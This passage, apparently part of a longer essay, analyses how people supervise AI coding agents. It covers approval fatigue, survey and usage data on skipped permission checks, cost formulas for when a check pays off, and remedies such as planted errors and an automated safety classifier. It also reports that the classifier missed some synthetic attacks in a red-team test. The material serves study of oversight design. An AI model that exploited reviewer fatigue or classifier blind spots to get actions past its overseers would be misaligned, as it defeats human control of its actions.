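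The results also don't support light review. Even the best policies send the reviewer about two-thirds of the actions, because the guard can't reliably tell the dangerous ones from the rest. The model may overestimate the reviewer's accuracy at the start of the day, when it assumes she makes no mistakes, and underestimate it later, because it assumes she never recovers.

The same curve applies to the earlier example of an agent that takes 200 actions a day, two of which could lose $5,000 each. With C = 50 and the actions in random order, a user who has to approve all 200 notices 48% of the errors and prevents an average loss of about $53 a day. If the agent asks only about the two expensive actions, she notices every error in them and prevents an average loss of $100 a day.

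### How people supervise AI agents at work

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they use and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning or skipped it, citing lack of time, fatigue and too much information. A third had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default.

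Many supervisors also adjust their checking much as the rules recommend. About 70% watch an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 77% take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Almost a third watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Deadlines have a less defensible effect. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work, reading none of the code and shipping it after a test. A deadline makes it harder for the reviewer to spare time for a check, but it doesn't reduce the loss if the code is wrong.

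These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Nearly half believed that they read permission requests carefully, yet only 13.6% of testers, a different group, refused a dangerous command. Usage records do not rely on self-report. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured the habits of experienced users described earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

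A user who has switched off approvals can intervene only by interrupting, so interruptions should increase somewhat even if her attention hasn't improved. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

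By the summer, skipping approvals was common. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In June, half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request for approval.

### What this does to the stopping rules

A reviewer who notices 80% of errors can simply enter 80% in the formulas, provided that the figure stays the same. The experiments suggest that it depends on the error rate p and on the number of outputs n that she has already checked that day. The cost of a check can change too, because people take less time over each output when errors are rare. A check then pays for itself by correcting errors only if

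p · d(p, n) · L > c(p, n),

where d is her detection probability, L the loss from an escaped error and c the cost of the check.

Suppose the invoice system gets 5% of entries wrong. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors however rare they are, a $3 check saves $4 on average. If she catches only 55% when errors are this rare, the check saves $2.75, which is less than it costs. If she also spends a third less time on each check because she rarely finds anything, the check costs $2 and is worth making again.

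A reviewer who misses a larger share of errors when they are rare can also overestimate how much a system has improved. Suppose she notices 80% of errors when 10% of entries are wrong but only 50% when 2% are. After the vendor reduces the error rate from 10% to 2%, the number of errors she finds per 100 checks falls from eight to one. If she still assumes that she notices 80%, she estimates the new error rate at 1.25%, an eightfold improvement instead of the actual fivefold one. The number of clean checks she needs to certify an error rate below 3% also depends on the share she notices, rising from 124 at 80% to 199 at 50%.

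Fatigue can give her a reason to pause the review until the next day. Suppose the error rate is 6%, and her probability of detecting an error starts at 80% each morning and falls by 0.4 percentage points with every check. After 75 checks it is 50%, and another check would save $3, the same as it costs. She should stop there and continue the next morning. If her detection probability stayed at 80%, every check would save $4.80, and she would work through the whole pile without a break.

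When outputs differ in importance, checking one also uses attention that the supervisor could have given to another. Checking a $5 action with a 1% chance of error can save at most five cents on average. If that check makes the supervisor 0.4 percentage points less likely to notice an error in a later $5,000 action with the same chance of error, it costs 20 cents on average, not counting the supervisor's time. A check can therefore do more harm than good even if the supervisor's time is free and the supervisor never makes a correct output worse.

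A company could add the supervisor's workload to the full recursion as a third number, alongside the checks made and the errors found. But it would first need to measure how her detection probability changes with workload, and a measurement from one task may not apply to another. The testers who approved dangerous commands had a much lower detection probability than the one used in most of the examples here.

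### Remedies that researchers have tested

It has proved hard to help people notice rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses, a second searcher and additional common targets. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts with common targets and feedback between blocks with rare targets and no feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

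Planted errors work on the same principle, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted errors also use up paid checks. If the invoice system makes errors in 5% of entries and the company plants ten known errors in every 100 entries the reviewer sees, the 100 checks cost $300 and the 90 real entries contain 4.5 errors on average. She has to notice 67% of the real errors to cover that cost, compared with 60% without planted errors. If the planted errors raise her detection probability from 50% to 65%, the company still loses money on the checks.

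Higher stakes can also help people notice rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. But when rarer targets earned higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. Telling a reviewer that a rare error is serious is therefore unlikely to fully make up for its rarity. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can undo an action, so that she can save her attention for the actions she can't undo.

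Asking people to approve a plan rather than individual requests may also change how much attention they pay. Users who approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests reject 39% of the plans it presents. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they review plans more accurately, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. A plan may also differ from what the agent later does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

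Users can also set rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either alternative. The people who wrote them had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make decisions while the agent was working, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

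The largest measured improvement came from an automated check. In the experiment with dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during a session. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have been expected to refuse about 16. Also requiring their approval would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

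The experimenters had planted these obvious dangers, whereas an attacker would look for actions that the classifier allows. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If an automated check handles routine actions, a person can give these changes more attention, but the errors that reach her will be rarer and harder to notice.

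Companies can also limit how much each person reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and teaching them to recognise fatigue. The possible gain depends on how fast people tire. With the decline assumed above, one person who checks 150 invoices in a day notices 50% of the errors on average, while two people who check 75 each notice 65%. At a 6% error rate, sharing the work prevents another $135 in losses a day, so it is worthwhile if the second reviewer adds less than that to the cost of the checks.
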